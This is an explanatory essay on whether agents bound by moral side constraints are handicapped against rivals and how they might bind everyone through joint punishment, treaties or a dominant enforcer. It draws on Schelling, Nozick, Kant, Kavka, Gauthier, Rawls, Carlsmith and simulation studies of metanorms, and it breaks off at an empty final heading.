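# Enforcing shared moral constraints on all competitors: punishment, treaties and dominant enforcers

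## Why a moral constraint can be a handicap, and the proposal to bind everyone

A side constraint is a rule that forbids an agent certain acts even when those acts would serve its goals. The term comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who argued that rights are side constraints on what anyone may do to another person, whatever good might come of it. Course notes from Pomona College illustrate the idea with a sheriff who can execute one innocent person to prevent a riot that would kill ten other innocent people. The execution would serve the goal of minimizing innocent deaths, but a sheriff who holds "do not kill the innocent" as a side constraint would refuse, even though the ten would die as a result.

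A moral constraint can also put the agent who keeps it at a disadvantage to its competitors. If two horse dealers work the same fair and only one will lie about a lame horse, the honest dealer loses some sales. Suppose his capital therefore grows by 5 percent a year and the liar's by 7. If they start with equal capital, the liar will have twice as much after about 37 years, and by then he can probably outbid the honest dealer for stock and pasture too. An agent's handicap is the growth, power or profit it gives up, relative to its rivals, by keeping a constraint. Firms and states can have handicaps too.

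A moral constraint is not always a handicap. An honest dealer may gain business if buyers learn whom to trust. The size of the handicap also depends on the rival, since one whose scruples limit him just as much has no edge. Where the handicap is real, an obvious remedy is to make the rule bind everyone. If nobody at the fair can get away with lying, the honest dealer is at no disadvantage. But this is difficult because some dealers never accepted the rule and do well by breaking it.

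### When good agents can copy their rivals

Some writers on the long-run future presume instead that good values carry no built-in disadvantage. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, named this the "strategy-stealing assumption" in 2019. It holds that agents with good values can copy any strategy open to their rivals. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in a 2025 talk titled *Can goodness compete?*, illustrates it with a utilitarian competing against an agent that wants only to make paperclips. Both can gather resources in the same way, and they differ only in what they do with the resources at the end.

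The argument for the assumption is one of symmetry. Suppose that agents with good values hold 99 percent of the world's resources and a rival holds 1 percent. Divide the 99 percent among 99 groups, each the size of the rival. If every group can do whatever the rival can do, each should on average end up with as much as the rival does, and good values keep their 99 percent. (This doesn't mean that imitating a rival move by move is wise, since the imitator may always be a step late. The claim is only that an equally good strategy is available.)

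A side constraint breaks the symmetry, because it takes some strategies off the list. Let $S$ be the set of strategies open to the rival, $F$ the ones that involve a forbidden act, and $V(s)$ the power that strategy $s$ brings. The handicap is then

$$H = \max_{s \in S} V(s) \; - \max_{s \in S \setminus F} V(s).$$

$H$ can't be negative, because removing strategies can't improve the best one available. It is zero if at least one of the most powerful strategies is clean, and positive otherwise. But the formula assumes that a strategy is worth the same no matter who plays it. A dealer known to be incapable of lying may close deals that a liar can't, which could shrink or reverse the handicap.

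A large head start delays the damage without preventing it. At the dealers' growth rates, a rival who begins with 1 percent of the wealth catches up with the other 99 percent after about 244 years. Few real advantages compound undisturbed for that long. Still, Carlsmith lists constraints of this kind among the ways the assumption may fail. Another is the edge that reckless agents have over agents who stop to reflect. He adds that the assumption grew out of a broadly consequentialist tradition, which judges acts by their results. Agents who think that way rarely rule out an act completely.

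A majority that can't copy a rival's methods may still be able to stop the rival from using them. That requires the majority to act together, and there is a well-studied reason why groups fail to do so even when every member would benefit.

### The prisoner's dilemma and free riding

The example changes if both dealers are willing to lie. With invented numbers, suppose each earns 3 if both are honest. If only one lies, he earns 4 and the honest dealer earns 1. If both lie, buyers grow wary of the whole fair and each dealer earns 2. Each dealer does better by lying whatever the other does, since 4 beats 3 and 2 beats 1. So both lie, and each earns 2 instead of the 3 he would have earned if both had been honest.

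Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The economist Thomas Schelling listed three conditions for it in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973). First, each party has one choice that is best for him whatever the other does. Second, each wants the other not to make that choice, whatever he does himself. For example, I want to lie, but I want you to be honest. Third, both do better if both give up their preferred choice than if both insist on it.

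With many dealers, the same structure produces free riding, which means benefiting from a joint effort without doing one's share. Every dealer at the fair benefits from its good name, including one who uses it to pass off a lame horse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* distinguishes cases in which people must contribute resources from cases in which they must refrain from something, such as polluting. Binding everyone to a moral rule involves both, because dealers must refrain from lying and someone must pay an inspector to catch those who lie. A dealer can be honest and still leave others to pay the inspector.

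### Hockey helmets

Schelling's example came from ice hockey. After Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins suffered a terrible head injury from an opponent's stick, *Newsweek* asked why players still skated without helmets. Some blamed vanity, and others thought a helmet would slow them down. One player admitted that going bareheaded was foolish and explained, "I don't-because the other guys don't." He said nobody would mind if the league made them all wear one. Green's injury so shook another player, Don Awrey, that he announced he would start wearing a helmet whatever anyone said, but Schelling notes that viewers of Boston's Channel 38 knew he did not.

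The economist Robert Frank explained the mechanism in a column in the Taipei Times (2005). A player without a helmet may see and hear a little better, or intimidate opponents more, which raises his team's chance of winning but also his own risk of injury. The other team's players then take off their helmets too, so the advantage disappears while the players still face the added risk.

Frank also writes that players almost always favor a helmet rule when they vote by secret ballot. This claim goes well beyond Schelling's evidence, which was one player's remark, and Frank's column identifies no particular ballot. By 1979 about 70 percent of players in the National Hockey League wore helmets without any rule. The league then made helmets compulsory only for newcomers and let established players sign a waiver to play without one. *NHLers Oppose Mandatory Helmet Rule*, by Danny Gray, collects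 some of the complaints that followed. The coach Don Cherry thought that helmets robbed players of their identity, and Doug Wilson, who had worn one after several concussions, believed that he played better without it. Real hockey players were probably never in a pure prisoner's dilemma, since many put on helmets without waiting for the others and a few would have voted against the rule.

The argument still holds despite the untidy history. A player can refuse to wear a helmet alone and sincerely support a rule that makes everyone wear one, because the rule would also put helmets on the other team, which his own choice can't do. Schelling also noticed that a rule can change how restraint looks to others. A player who chooses to wear a helmet may look timid, but a baseball batter doesn't when his league requires one.

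### How many must join before restraint pays

A group can also restrain itself while others carry on, which is a middle case between one player acting alone and a rule for the whole league. Schelling uses k for the size of the smallest group whose members, even if nobody else joins, are better off restraining themselves than they would be if nobody did.

Suppose a hundred dealers at the fair all lie, and count their earnings as zero. Each dealer who turns honest raises everyone's earnings by 1, including his own, because buyers trust the fair a little more. He also loses 30 in sales that only a lie would have closed. With $r$ honest dealers, each honest dealer earns $r - 30$ and each liar earns $r$. Thirty honest dealers break even, so k is 31. At that size, the honest dealers gain 1 each and the 69 liars gain 31 each. If all hundred were honest, everyone would gain 70.

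Reaching k doesn't hold the group together. If 31 dealers are honest and one goes back to lying, that dealer's gain rises from 1 to 30. The group's success doesn't necessarily draw in the other dealers either. Schelling points out that a restrained coalition can be too large, leaving the people outside it with no reason to form one of their own. Here that happens once 70 dealers are honest, because the remaining 30 couldn't gain even if they all turned honest at once.

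Once a group reaches k members, restraint stops being a loss in absolute terms, but agents with a moral constraint are still at a disadvantage relative to those without one. In this example, each honest dealer earns 30 less than each liar whether the group has 31, 70 or 99 members. (The gap is constant because of the numbers chosen. In some of Schelling's diagrams it widens as more people join, and in others it narrows.) Where wealth buys further wealth, an honest group well above k can prosper and still lose market share year after year.

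The size of k depends on the activity. Shipowners who want a lighthouse need only enough subscribers to cover its cost, however many other ships use the light for free. In whaling, the number who stay outside the agreement matters more, because if enough vessels hunt without limit, restraint isn't worthwhile for the others, however many of them there are. A rule against lying could resemble either case, depending on whether buyers can tell honest dealers from the rest.

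Schelling says that people may restrain themselves because of an enforceable contract, someone's coercion, or a golden rule. Agents with a side constraint already follow a golden rule, so they hold back whether or not there are k of them. What would make the others hold back depends on which of two kinds of problem they face. Some good arrangements sustain themselves once people reach them, like driving on the same side of the road. Others, such as cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, need coercion, an enforceable contract, a central decision, or some way to make each person's choice depend on everyone else's. The rule being enforced need not be a good one. Schelling observes that the people organizing the restraint may be racketeers enforcing a code of silence.

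### When some values simply win

In Schelling's helmet story, everyone would like the rule. Carlsmith's talk warns against assuming that all harmful competition is like that. He distinguishes competition that leaves every party worse off than some available alternative from competition in which some values win. Arms races are his everyday example of the first kind, because both sides would rather have smaller arsenals and spend the savings elsewhere. The remedy is coordination through credible and stable commitments, which is often hard in practice, but neither side wants the waste. When one side is winning because of what it is willing to do, it has no such reason to stop.

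Whether both dealers would accept a rule requiring honesty depends on whether one of them is already honest on principle. If both are willing to lie, they earn 2 each, and the rule raises each to 3, so both will sign. If one is honest on principle, he earns 1 and the liar earns 4. The rule would again bring each to 3, but the liar would lose by it because he already benefits from the other's honesty without being honest himself. An agent known to have unconditional scruples has given up a threat he could otherwise have bargained with, which is to lie if the other lies.

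He could offer the liar money instead. The rule is worth 2 to him and costs the liar 1, so any payment between 1 and 2 leaves both better off than before. The fair becomes honest, but the liar is still ahead by at least 2, compared with 3 before, so most of the handicap remains. Payment also works only if the rival wants something that money can buy more of. Carlsmith's hardest case is a competitor that wants growth for its own sake, so nobody can offer it a slower race as a gain.

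He concludes that where good values are at an inherent disadvantage, the classic answer is to prevent or constrain the competition itself. This prospect frightens him, because the control it requires could turn out oppressive or stagnant. Constraining competition also brings back the proposal to bind everyone, but it is now clear that some of them will not consent.

Agents who share a moral constraint can try to bind everyone to it in three main ways. In joint punishment, they share the burden of penalizing violators until violators lose more than they gain by breaking the rule. With a treaty, they formally agree to the rule and try to make joining more beneficial than staying out, for example by refusing to trade with outsiders. They can also back one dominant enforcer, an agent too strong for any violator to defy. In the extreme case, the result is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls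 a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top.

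## Does holding a constraint give an agent reason to force it on others?

All three methods need agents who want the rule enforced. Agents who refuse to lie may not want this, even if they dislike lying. The honest dealer's constraint concerns his own lies. If he tells none, he has kept it, even if every other dealer at the fair lies all day, so it doesn't seem to give him a reason to spend money to make them stop.

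### "I must not" and "as little as possible"

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick contrasted side constraints with a "utilitarianism of rights". Someone with a side constraint against killing thinks "I must not kill", while a utilitarian of rights thinks that as few killings as possible should happen, whoever commits them. If a sheriff could prevent a deadly riot only by executing an innocent man, a utilitarian of rights would execute the man. On Nozick's view, the sheriff must refuse. The rioters wrong the people they then kill, but the sheriff wrongs nobody by refusing.

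The difference matters for enforcement. Let $n_i$ be the number of lies that dealer $i$ tells in a year. An honest dealer has kept his constraint if his own $n_i$ is zero. A dealer who wants as little lying as possible cares about the total, $\sum_j n_j$. Suppose an inspector would prevent 40 lies a year. The total falls by 40, so the second dealer has a reason to pay the inspector. The first dealer's own count is zero either way, so his constraint gives him no reason to pay. (It gives him no reason to object either, provided the inspector can work without the dealer having to lie.)

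A dealer who would tell one lie to prevent two has a direct reason to enforce honesty on others, but he needs enforcement less than a dealer who will never lie. The first dealer would lie today if that earned him enough to hire inspectors tomorrow, so he can copy most of what his rivals do. The dealer who will never lie bears the full competitive disadvantage, and his motive for enforcement has to come from something other than the constraint.

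The dealer's reason to force his rule against lying on others might come from his goals. Perhaps he wants to get rich, and competitors who lie are taking his customers. That motive is real, and it may be enough for some coalitions. But it doesn't depend on whether the rule is good, since a dealer with a pointless scruple loses customers too. It also disappears if he finds a cheaper way to compete, or if somebody else is already paying the inspector.

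Wanting to force a rule on others also does not entitle anyone to do it. Nozick traced the legitimacy of the state's basic coercive power to "the moral prohibitions it is permissible to enforce", which allows for prohibitions that nobody may enforce. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, he wrote in a later book that a society should coercively demand only an "ethics of respect", meaning a set of negative rights, which are rights not to have other people do certain things to you.

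An argument for enforcement has to give the agent a motive to force the constraint on others, permission to do so, or both. Three possible arguments appeal to the defense of victims, Kant's theory of coercion, and fairness among competitors. We can test each on a horse dealer who won't kill a rival, lie about a horse, or trade on the sabbath, even though each scruple could cost him money.

### Defending the victims

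A bystander may stop one dealer from murdering another even if the bystander has lost no business himself, because the victim has a claim against being killed and the bystander acts on the victim's behalf. In the state of nature that Nozick adopted from John Locke, people whose rights have been violated may exact compensation themselves, and punishing the offender is acceptable to the extent that it prevents a repetition.

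This argument easily covers killing. It also covers many lies, because a farmer who pays full price for a lame horse is a victim too. It doesn't cover harmless lies, such as praising a colleague's ugly hat, or sabbath trading, where buyer and seller are both content. A believer might answer that God will punish the whole town for the trading, which would make everyone there a potential victim. The argument then works only for people who share that belief, and the trader presumably doesn't.

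Consent limits the argument further. People can waive many of their rights, as boxers do when they step into a ring, so an enforcer can't justify force as defending someone who has freely agreed to what is happening to him.

Under Nozick's theory, even when there is a clear victim, bystanders may intervene but have no duty to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, for him, having a right does not entail having a right to its protection. Protection is a service that someone owes you only through some special dealing between you, usually a contract. A dealer who walks past a farmer being swindled therefore violates no one's rights. Concern for the farmer would move him to intervene, and many honest people have that concern, but it is a goal, and he could keep his own constraint perfectly without it.

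### Hindering a hindrance

In *The Science of Right* (1797), Kant argues that the idea of a right already includes permission to coerce. An action is right, he says, if it can coexist with everyone's freedom under a universal law, so a wrong is an obstacle to freedom. Coercion is also an obstacle to freedom, but whatever resists an obstacle to an effect helps bring that effect about. Coercion used against a wrong is therefore itself right, as a "hindering of a hindrance of freedom". Kant's example is a creditor, whose right to his money means that he may have the debtor forced to pay, not merely that he may appeal to the debtor's conscience.

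Kant's argument applies only to outward actions. I may not coerce a man for being indifferent to my freedom, or for wishing to violate it, as long as he doesn't interfere with it. So a coalition could use this argument to justify forcing rivals to behave honestly, but not forcing them to value honesty.

Killing is plainly a hindrance to freedom, but lying is a harder case. Kant, though known for forbidding all lies, treats only some of them as violations of enforceable right. He says people may tell each other things "truly and honestly, or untruly and dishonestly", because listeners are free to believe them or not. A lie counts in law only if it directly infringes someone's right, for example when a man invents a contract to take another's property. By this test, the law could not forbid a horse dealer to lie about his war record. It could probably forbid him to lie to sell a lame horse,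 since that lie is meant to get the buyer's money, though Kant's remark that listeners are free to disbelieve counts against this.

The sabbath rule has the weakest case for enforcement. A man who sells a horse on the sabbath to a willing buyer hinders nobody's freedom. If the observant dealers shut his stall, they hinder his freedom, and on Kant's argument he could rightly resist them.

Kant goes further than Nozick in one respect. He holds that when wrong can't otherwise be avoided, people have a duty of right to enter a society that secures what belongs to each person. This comes close to a duty to help set up an enforcer. But nobody may bind others to more than they can bind him to in return, so a coalition that inspects its rivals' horses must let them inspect its own.

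### Fairness among competitors

The honest dealer may feel that the liar is cheating him as well as the farmer. Kavka develops this thought in *When Two 'Wrongs' Make a Right* (1983), which treats a large part of morality as a system of mutual constraints for mutual benefit. On this view, someone who breaks the rules while others keep them is unfairly free riding on their restraint and deserves punishment.

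The complaint applies to killing and lying, since liars do better at a fair where buyers generally trust what they hear. Whether it applies to the sabbath depends on what the rule is for. If every dealer would like a weekly day off but none can afford to close alone, a common closing day works like the helmet rule, and a dealer who opens anyway is exploiting the rest. If the day is sacred to some dealers but means nothing to the one who opens, he has not joined a scheme of mutual benefit. He gains their customers, but Nozick denied that receiving a benefit is enough to create an obligation. In his example, your neighbors set up a public address system and take turns entertaining the street. You have enjoyed listening, but Nozick thought you needn't give up a day when your turn comes.

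A more serious weakness of fairness as a reason for enforcement is that letting the honest dealer lie would also make everyone equal. Kavka argues that it is sometimes permissible to violate a rule to protect oneself from the disadvantage of complying while others don't, which he calls a defensive violation. One of his examples is a widget manufacturer who must bribe foreign officials or lose his life's work to competitors who regularly pay bribes. Another is corporate tax in Italy at the time, when companies underreported their profits by 30 to 70 percent and the authorities expected it. The manager of an American bank's Italian subsidiary reported honestly, and the bank paid more than its fair share.

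Kavka puts four restrictions on this excuse. There must be no effective authority that punishes violations, and the firm must be in real danger from its rivals. The vital interests of its owners or employees must be at stake. Those interests must also outweigh the harm to bystanders and to competitors who still comply. The last restriction limits the excuse most, because a firm that violates defensively becomes a free rider too, on the firms that are still honest. If enough firms do the same, the practice of restraint collapses.

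*Breaking the Law Under Competitive Pressure* (Hughes, 2019) argues on broadly Kantian grounds that businesspeople must obey laws that directly define rights to use physical or financial resources, even if obeying ruins the business. Fairness or self-preservation may justify breaking other kinds of laws. If Hughes is right, an honest firm's interest in enforcement is greatest for laws that protect other people's property, because the firm can't justifiably escape its disadvantage by breaking them too.

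Together, the three arguments support enforcing bans on killing and on lies that take something from someone, but they give little support for enforcing a ban on sabbath trading. A coalition to enforce that ban would have to rely on its members' commercial interest, and the people it coerced would have a good case against it.

### When effective punishment needs a forbidden act

Suppose the honest dealers decide to act. The best way to catch a liar is to send a decoy who pretends to be a farmer with money and no knowledge of horses. But that pretence is a deception, so the dealers can't use it if their constraint is "never deceive".

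Suppose a lie is worth 30 to a dealer, and the heaviest penalty the coalition will impose is 100 because it also has scruples about punishment. A calculating liar stops if the chance of being caught times the penalty exceeds his gain. With decoys, the coalition catches half of all lies, so a liar expects to lose 50 and stops. With open inspection alone, it catches a tenth, so he expects to lose 10 and keeps lying. Deterring him would then take a penalty above 300. The coalition in this example has enough money and members, but it can't deter him because its own honesty rules out decoys.

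Christine Korsgaard writes in *The Right to Lie* that Kant's moral philosophy seems to leave us "powerless in the face of evil" because it sets an ideal of conduct that we must meet whatever others do. She proposes a two-level theory. We must always act on principles that everyone could act on (the universalizability test), but we may sometimes set aside the more demanding ideal of respect for humanity when dealing with wrongdoers. *Kantian Maxims and Lying* disputes this, arguing that the test is as strict about lying as the ideal is.

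The dealers might also rewrite their constraint as "never deceive the innocent". The decoy would still violate this version, even though it sounds like what they meant all along. The coalition sends him because it doesn't know who is lying, so if 10 dealers in 100 lie and he visits them all, he deceives 90 honest people. The dealers could avoid this by announcing that decoys will visit the fair and requiring everyone who rents a stall to consent. Most people would probably find that acceptable, but it works only on rivals who agree.

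Threats raise a similar difficulty, which philosophers examined in the debate about nuclear deterrence. A state may be able to prevent an attack only by threatening a retaliation that would kill huge numbers of innocent people. *Nuclear Deterrence and Wrongful Intentions* (1989) states the principle at issue. If an act would be wrong in some situation, then planning to do it if that situation comes about is wrong too. On this principle, if the retaliation would be wrong, sincerely threatening it is also wrong, even if the threat prevents the attack and nobody dies.

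In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Kavka (1978) argued that when deterrence matters enough, it can be permissible to form the intention to retaliate even though retaliating would be wrong. In *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, he observes that such intentions can prevent serious offenses without harming anyone. McMahan, in *Deterrence and Deontology*, also rejects the argument from wrongful intentions, though he thinks there are other strong moral arguments against nuclear deterrence. Dworkin (1985), in *Nuclear Intentions*, holds that if making a threat is legitimate, carrying it out needs no separate justification.

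Kavka's exception helps a scrupulous coalition less than it seems to. The threat has to be believable, and rivals know that the coalition's members won't kill innocent people. If the members also refuse to lie, they can't make the threat as a bluff either. The same reputation that makes others willing to sign agreements with them makes this threat ineffective.

That leaves a coalition with means such as open inspection, fines, expulsion from the market, refusal to trade, and force aimed at the violators themselves. These may well be enough, but a less scrupulous enforcer could use all of them and others too. So when the coalition tries to enforce its constraints, it faces the same handicap it set out to remove.

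### Scruples that depend on the other side

An agent could avoid much of this trouble by applying its scruples only to those who share them. The philosopher David Gauthier made this the basis of his theory in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), where he tries to derive morality from self-interest. His "constrained maximizers" keep to terms close to those everyone would have accepted in a fair bargain, as long as they expect their partners to do the same. With anyone else they pursue their own advantage, as "straightforward maximizers" do with everyone.

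Whether this pays depends on how well people can read each other. Take the two dealers' earnings again, with 3 each if both are honest, 2 each if both lie, and 4 for a liar who meets an honest man, who gets 1. Let a share $r$ of the dealers be constrained maximizers. When two of them meet, they recognize each other with probability $p$ and are honest, and otherwise both lie. When one meets a straightforward maximizer, he takes him for an honest man with probability $q$ and loses out, and otherwise both lie. On average the constrained dealer earns $2 + rp - (1-r)q$ and the straightforward one earns $2 + 2rq$. The constrained dealer does better if

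$$\frac{p}{q} > 1 + \frac{1}{r}.$$

If half the dealers are constrained, they must be more than three times as likely to recognize one another as to be exploited by a cheat. If only 5 percent are constrained, they must be more than 21 times as likely. A small minority of conditional cooperators therefore has to judge character extremely well.

Making honesty conditional also restores the threat that an unconditionally honest agent has given up. A constrained maximizer can tell a rival that he will be honest if the rival is and dishonest otherwise, and this threat doesn't require an inspector.

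An agent might follow a moral constraint only as long as its rivals do. I think whether this still counts as a moral constraint depends on who suffers when the agent stops following it. A pacifist who fights off an attacker, for example, has at least aimed his violence at the attacker.

A dealer who lies to farmers because his rival does is deceiving people who have lied to nobody. If he was honest for the farmers' sake, his rival's lies give him no reason to start lying. If he starts anyway, his honesty was part of a bargain with the other dealers that never included the farmers. Two constrained maximizers who both profited from swindling farmers could even cooperate in doing so.

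One of Carlsmith's objections to Gauthier concerns the step from having a disposition to acting on it. Gauthier argues that because being disposed to keep agreements benefits an agent, it is rational to keep them even when the agent would gain more by breaking them. Carlsmith imagines a man who accepts ten million dollars to press a button that will make him tear out some of his hair whenever he hears a certain word. Pressing the button was sensible, but tearing out the hair still seems irrational. Gauthier's case is harder to defend, because his agents never made the agreement they are supposed to keep. They would have accepted it in an imagined negotiation, but people would accept all kinds of things in some imagined negotiation or other. A violator who never agreed to a coalition's rule can object to its enforcement on the same grounds.

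Carlsmith also thinks Gauthier gives the wrong reasons for behaving well. On Gauthier's theory, a man who beats up a homeless stranger for fun has made a complicated mistake about his own interests, and the stranger's pain matters only as part of the explanation. Carlsmith once considered this objection close to decisive but now gives it less weight, partly because any theory that tries to give selfish agents a reason to be moral has to appeal to what they want.

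Carlsmith's main objection to Gauthier's theory is about power. In his example, Big and Little can each give themselves one happy day or give the other two. Big can also get three happy days by burning Little alive. Cooperation would give Big only two, so if he is an egoist, Gauthier's theory permits him to burn Little. Animals and people not yet born are in Little's position, since they can't offer the powerful much, if anything, in return. A coalition of constrained maximizers would protect its members from each other, but it would have no reason of its own to stop outsiders from harming the weak. Carlsmith grants that much of everyday morality is based on reciprocity and that people who cooperate often come to care about each other, but he wouldn't count on this to protect someone like Little.

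### The case for leaving violators alone

Even agents with a motive, permission and morally acceptable means to enforce a constraint might decide not to. John Rawls gave the best-known argument for such restraint between societies in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). He argued that liberal societies should tolerate nonliberal societies that are "decent", meaning that they don't attack their neighbors, they respect basic human rights, including freedom from slavery, and they consult the groups within them before making decisions. His invented example was Kazanistan, where only Muslims may hold high political office but other religions can practice freely. Rawls argued that liberal societies should neither punish Kazanistan nor pressure it with sanctions, and should treat it as an equal member in good standing of the society of peoples.

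Part of his reasoning is that reasonable people disagree about how to live, and a liberal society already accepts such disagreement among its own citizens. He also thought that decent societies can reform themselves, and that contempt from outside makes reform less likely. An enforcer may also be mistaken about its code, and if nobody is free to live differently, it will have trouble discovering the mistake.

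Rawls did not extend tolerance to "outlaw states", which wage aggressive war or violate basic human rights. He thought they may face sanctions and, in grave cases, intervention. He would therefore support enforcing constraints against killing and slavery, but not sabbath observance.

Critics reply that tolerating violators abandons their victims. A Christian in Kazanistan who can never hold high office didn't agree to that arrangement, and foreign governments' respect for her government doesn't help her. The harm falls on her rather than on the people who tolerate it. And if others tolerate a society that gains wealth or territory by doing what they refuse to do, more people may end up living under its rules.

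The force of this reply depends on Nozick's contrast. Someone who holds only a side constraint can truthfully say that he has done nothing to the woman in Kazanistan. That answer isn't enough for someone who wants as few people as possible to suffer her treatment, though he still has to ask whether sanctions would help her or make her life worse. Most people who keep moral constraints probably hold a mixture of the two views. They would feel uneasy about doing nothing, but would much prefer that somebody else took on the burden of acting.

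## Joint punishment and the size a coalition needs

If only a few honest dealers at a fair boycott liars, they mostly hurt themselves, because the liars can trade with everyone else. If nearly every dealer joins the boycott, a liar soon goes out of business. So whether punishment removes the enforcers' handicap depends on what share of the wealth they hold.

### A simple model

The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Enforcers hold a share $x$ of all resources and violators hold the rest. Without scruples or punishment, everyone would grow at the same rate $g$. The enforcers' handicap is $h$ a year. They also spend $c(1-x)$ on punishing, so they pay more when there are more violators to punish. Violators lose $sx$, because they meet more punishment when there are more enforcers. The full sanction $s$ is what a violator would lose each year if practically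 everyone else were an enforcer, after allowing for the violations that nobody notices. The growth rates are

$$\text{enforcers: } g - h - c(1-x), \qquad \text{violators: } g - sx.$$

Enforcers gain ground when they grow faster than violators, which happens when

$$x > \frac{h+c}{s+c}.$$

The fraction on the right is the critical share. If the handicap is 1 percent a year, punishers lose 2 percent by punishing, and the full sanction is 5 percent, the critical share is 3/7, or about 43 percent.

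A coalition with 30 percent of the resources grows 2.4 percentage points a year slower than $g$, while violators grow only 1.5 points slower. The coalition falls behind by 0.9 points a year, the gap widens as its share shrinks, and after about 85 years it holds 10 percent. A coalition that starts with 60 percent grows 1.8 points slower than $g$, but violators grow 3 points slower. It gains 1.2 points a year on them and holds 90 percent after about 80 years. This is a stronger result than reaching Schelling's k, where restraint became worthwhile but the liars stayed ahead.

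A coalition with less than 2/7 of the resources, or about 29 percent, would do better not to punish, because punishing slows the enforcers more than it slows the violators. With 10 percent of the resources, enforcers who punish lose 2.3 points a year to their rivals, compared with 1 point if they only keep the constraint. Between 29 and 43 percent, punishing slows the enforcers' decline but can't stop it.

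The full sanction $s$ must also exceed the handicap $h$. If they are equal, the critical share is 100 percent, and if $s$ is smaller, a single violator in a world of enforcers still outgrows them. Detection is therefore very important. Suppose the penalty is 10 percent a year and the coalition catches half of all violations, so that $s$ is 5 percent. If it catches only a tenth because of its scruples about decoys, $s$ falls to 1 percent, which equals the handicap, so no coalition is large enough. Reducing the burden of punishment on enforcers has a more limited effect. Even with no burden at all, the critical share would still be $h/s$, or 20 percent when $s$ is 5 percent.

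The model treats violators as unable to change. A calculating violator would compare his losses from punishment with the handicap of obeying, and would reform once $sx$ exceeded $h$, which with these numbers happens when enforcers hold more than 20 percent. A coalition with 30 percent could therefore deter rivals who care only about growth, although it would slowly lose to rivals who broke the rule regardless. But a violator who reforms only to avoid punishment has no reason to start punishing others.

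### Leaving the punishment to others

Suppose some agents comply with the constraint but never punish. They grow at $g-h$, while enforcers grow at $g-h$ minus $c$ times the violators' share. These agents therefore outgrow the enforcers as long as any violators remain. Henrich and Boyd (2001), in *Why People Punish Defectors*, call them second-order free riders.

This can ruin a coalition that looks large enough. Suppose violators hold 40 percent of the resources and law-abiding agents hold 60 percent. If the law-abiding share is 55 percent enforcers and 5 percent compliers, the violators shrink towards zero and the enforcers end up with about 86 percent. If it is 40 percent enforcers and 20 percent compliers, the violators decline for nearly four centuries, to about 16 percent. Over that time the compliers outgrow everyone else, and the enforcers' share falls to 20 percent. Breaking the rule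 then once again brings faster growth than obeying it, and the violators recover and eventually take over.

A coalition that wins can still lose later. Each new wave of violators shifts some wealth from enforcers to compliers, who have kept the constraint all along, so the enforcers are weaker when the next wave comes.

### Punishing those who don't punish

An obvious fix is to also punish compliers who don't punish violators. In 1986 the political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed that metanorms, or norms about enforcing other norms, could sustain a norm. Under a metanorm, the honest dealers would boycott anyone who kept trading with a known liar.

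Axelrod tested this in a computer simulation with 20 agents. An agent that defects gains 3 points, and each of the others loses 1. Any agent that sees the defection can punish it, which takes 9 points from the defector and 2 from the punisher. Each agent has a level of boldness, which sets how much risk of discovery it will accept, and a level of vengefulness, which is its chance of punishing a defection it sees. Every four rounds, agents with high scores are copied and agents with low scores disappear, with occasional random mutations. The norm tends to collapse in this version, because vengeful agents lose points by punishing while every agent shares the benefit.

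Axelrod then let agents also punish anyone they saw fail to punish a defector. The punished agent lost 9 points, and the punisher again lost 2. In five runs of 100 generations each, the norm became established every time.

Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, ran the simulation 1,000 times for up to a million generations. They confirmed that the norm was almost always in place after 100 generations, but found that it usually collapsed in the long run. Once agents have become very timid, they defect only when hardly anyone can see. An agent that sees a defection and doesn't punish it is then unlikely to be seen either, so lenient agents do slightly better. Vengefulness declines until boldness becomes advantageous again.

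When Galan and Izquierdo raised the reward for defecting from 3 points to 10, the norm surprisingly held in almost all runs. More agents were tempted to defect, so there were more chances to catch those who were lenient toward defectors. Similarly, a coalition whose rule nobody has broken for years may lose track of which members would still help enforce it.

Axelrod's penalties were also extreme. In one round an agent could lose up to 171 points for defecting and up to 3,078 for failing to punish. When Galan and Izquierdo divided by ten both the penalty for failing to punish and the points an agent lost by imposing it, the norm collapsed quickly. They consider these smaller numbers more realistic. People may grumble at a colleague who comes late to a meeting, but they seldom grumble at colleagues who didn't complain about the lateness.

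Another assumption helps the metanorm even more. The metanorm needs agents that are willing to punish lenient agents as well as defectors. Axelrod gave each agent a single level of vengefulness, so an agent that punished defectors was equally ready to punish lenient agents. Galan and Izquierdo doubt that the norm could last without this link, since some agents could then obey it without taking on the burden of enforcing it.

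### Copying the majority

Henrich and Boyd accept that adding further levels of punishment only moves the free riding to a higher level, but they point out that people also gain less from free riding at each level, because punishment is needed less often. If almost everyone obeys, punishers have to act only when someone slips up, and people who punish non-punishers have to act only when someone slips up and someone else then fails to react.

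A weak habit of copying the majority can then outweigh the saving. In Henrich and Boyd's model, people partly copy whoever earns most and partly copy what is common. Let $\alpha$ be the weight on copying what is common, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the last level of punishment is level $i$, that level is stable when $\alpha$ exceeds roughly

$$\alpha_i \approx \frac{\varphi e}{\rho}\,(Ne)^{i-1}.$$

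Here $\varphi$ is what a punisher loses by punishing someone, $\rho$ is what the punished person loses, $e$ is the rate of mistakes and $N$ is the size of the group. Suppose a group of 20 people make mistakes 1 percent of the time, and a punisher loses a third as much as the person punished. The weight on conformity needed to sustain cooperation is then about 0.3 percent with one level of punishment, about 0.07 percent with two and about 0.01 percent with three. Without any punishment, it would be above 50 percent. Once the last level is stable, each level keeps the one below it stable, down to the original rule.

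The calculation works only if mistakes are rare enough that $Ne$ is less than 1, a condition that is harder to meet in larger groups. It also assumes that cooperation and punishment are already common. A population in which everyone defects and nobody punishes is also stable, and conformity helps keep it that way. Conformity could therefore help a coalition of honest dealers stay dominant once they were the majority, but it would work against them while most people were still liars.

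### Waiting for enough partners

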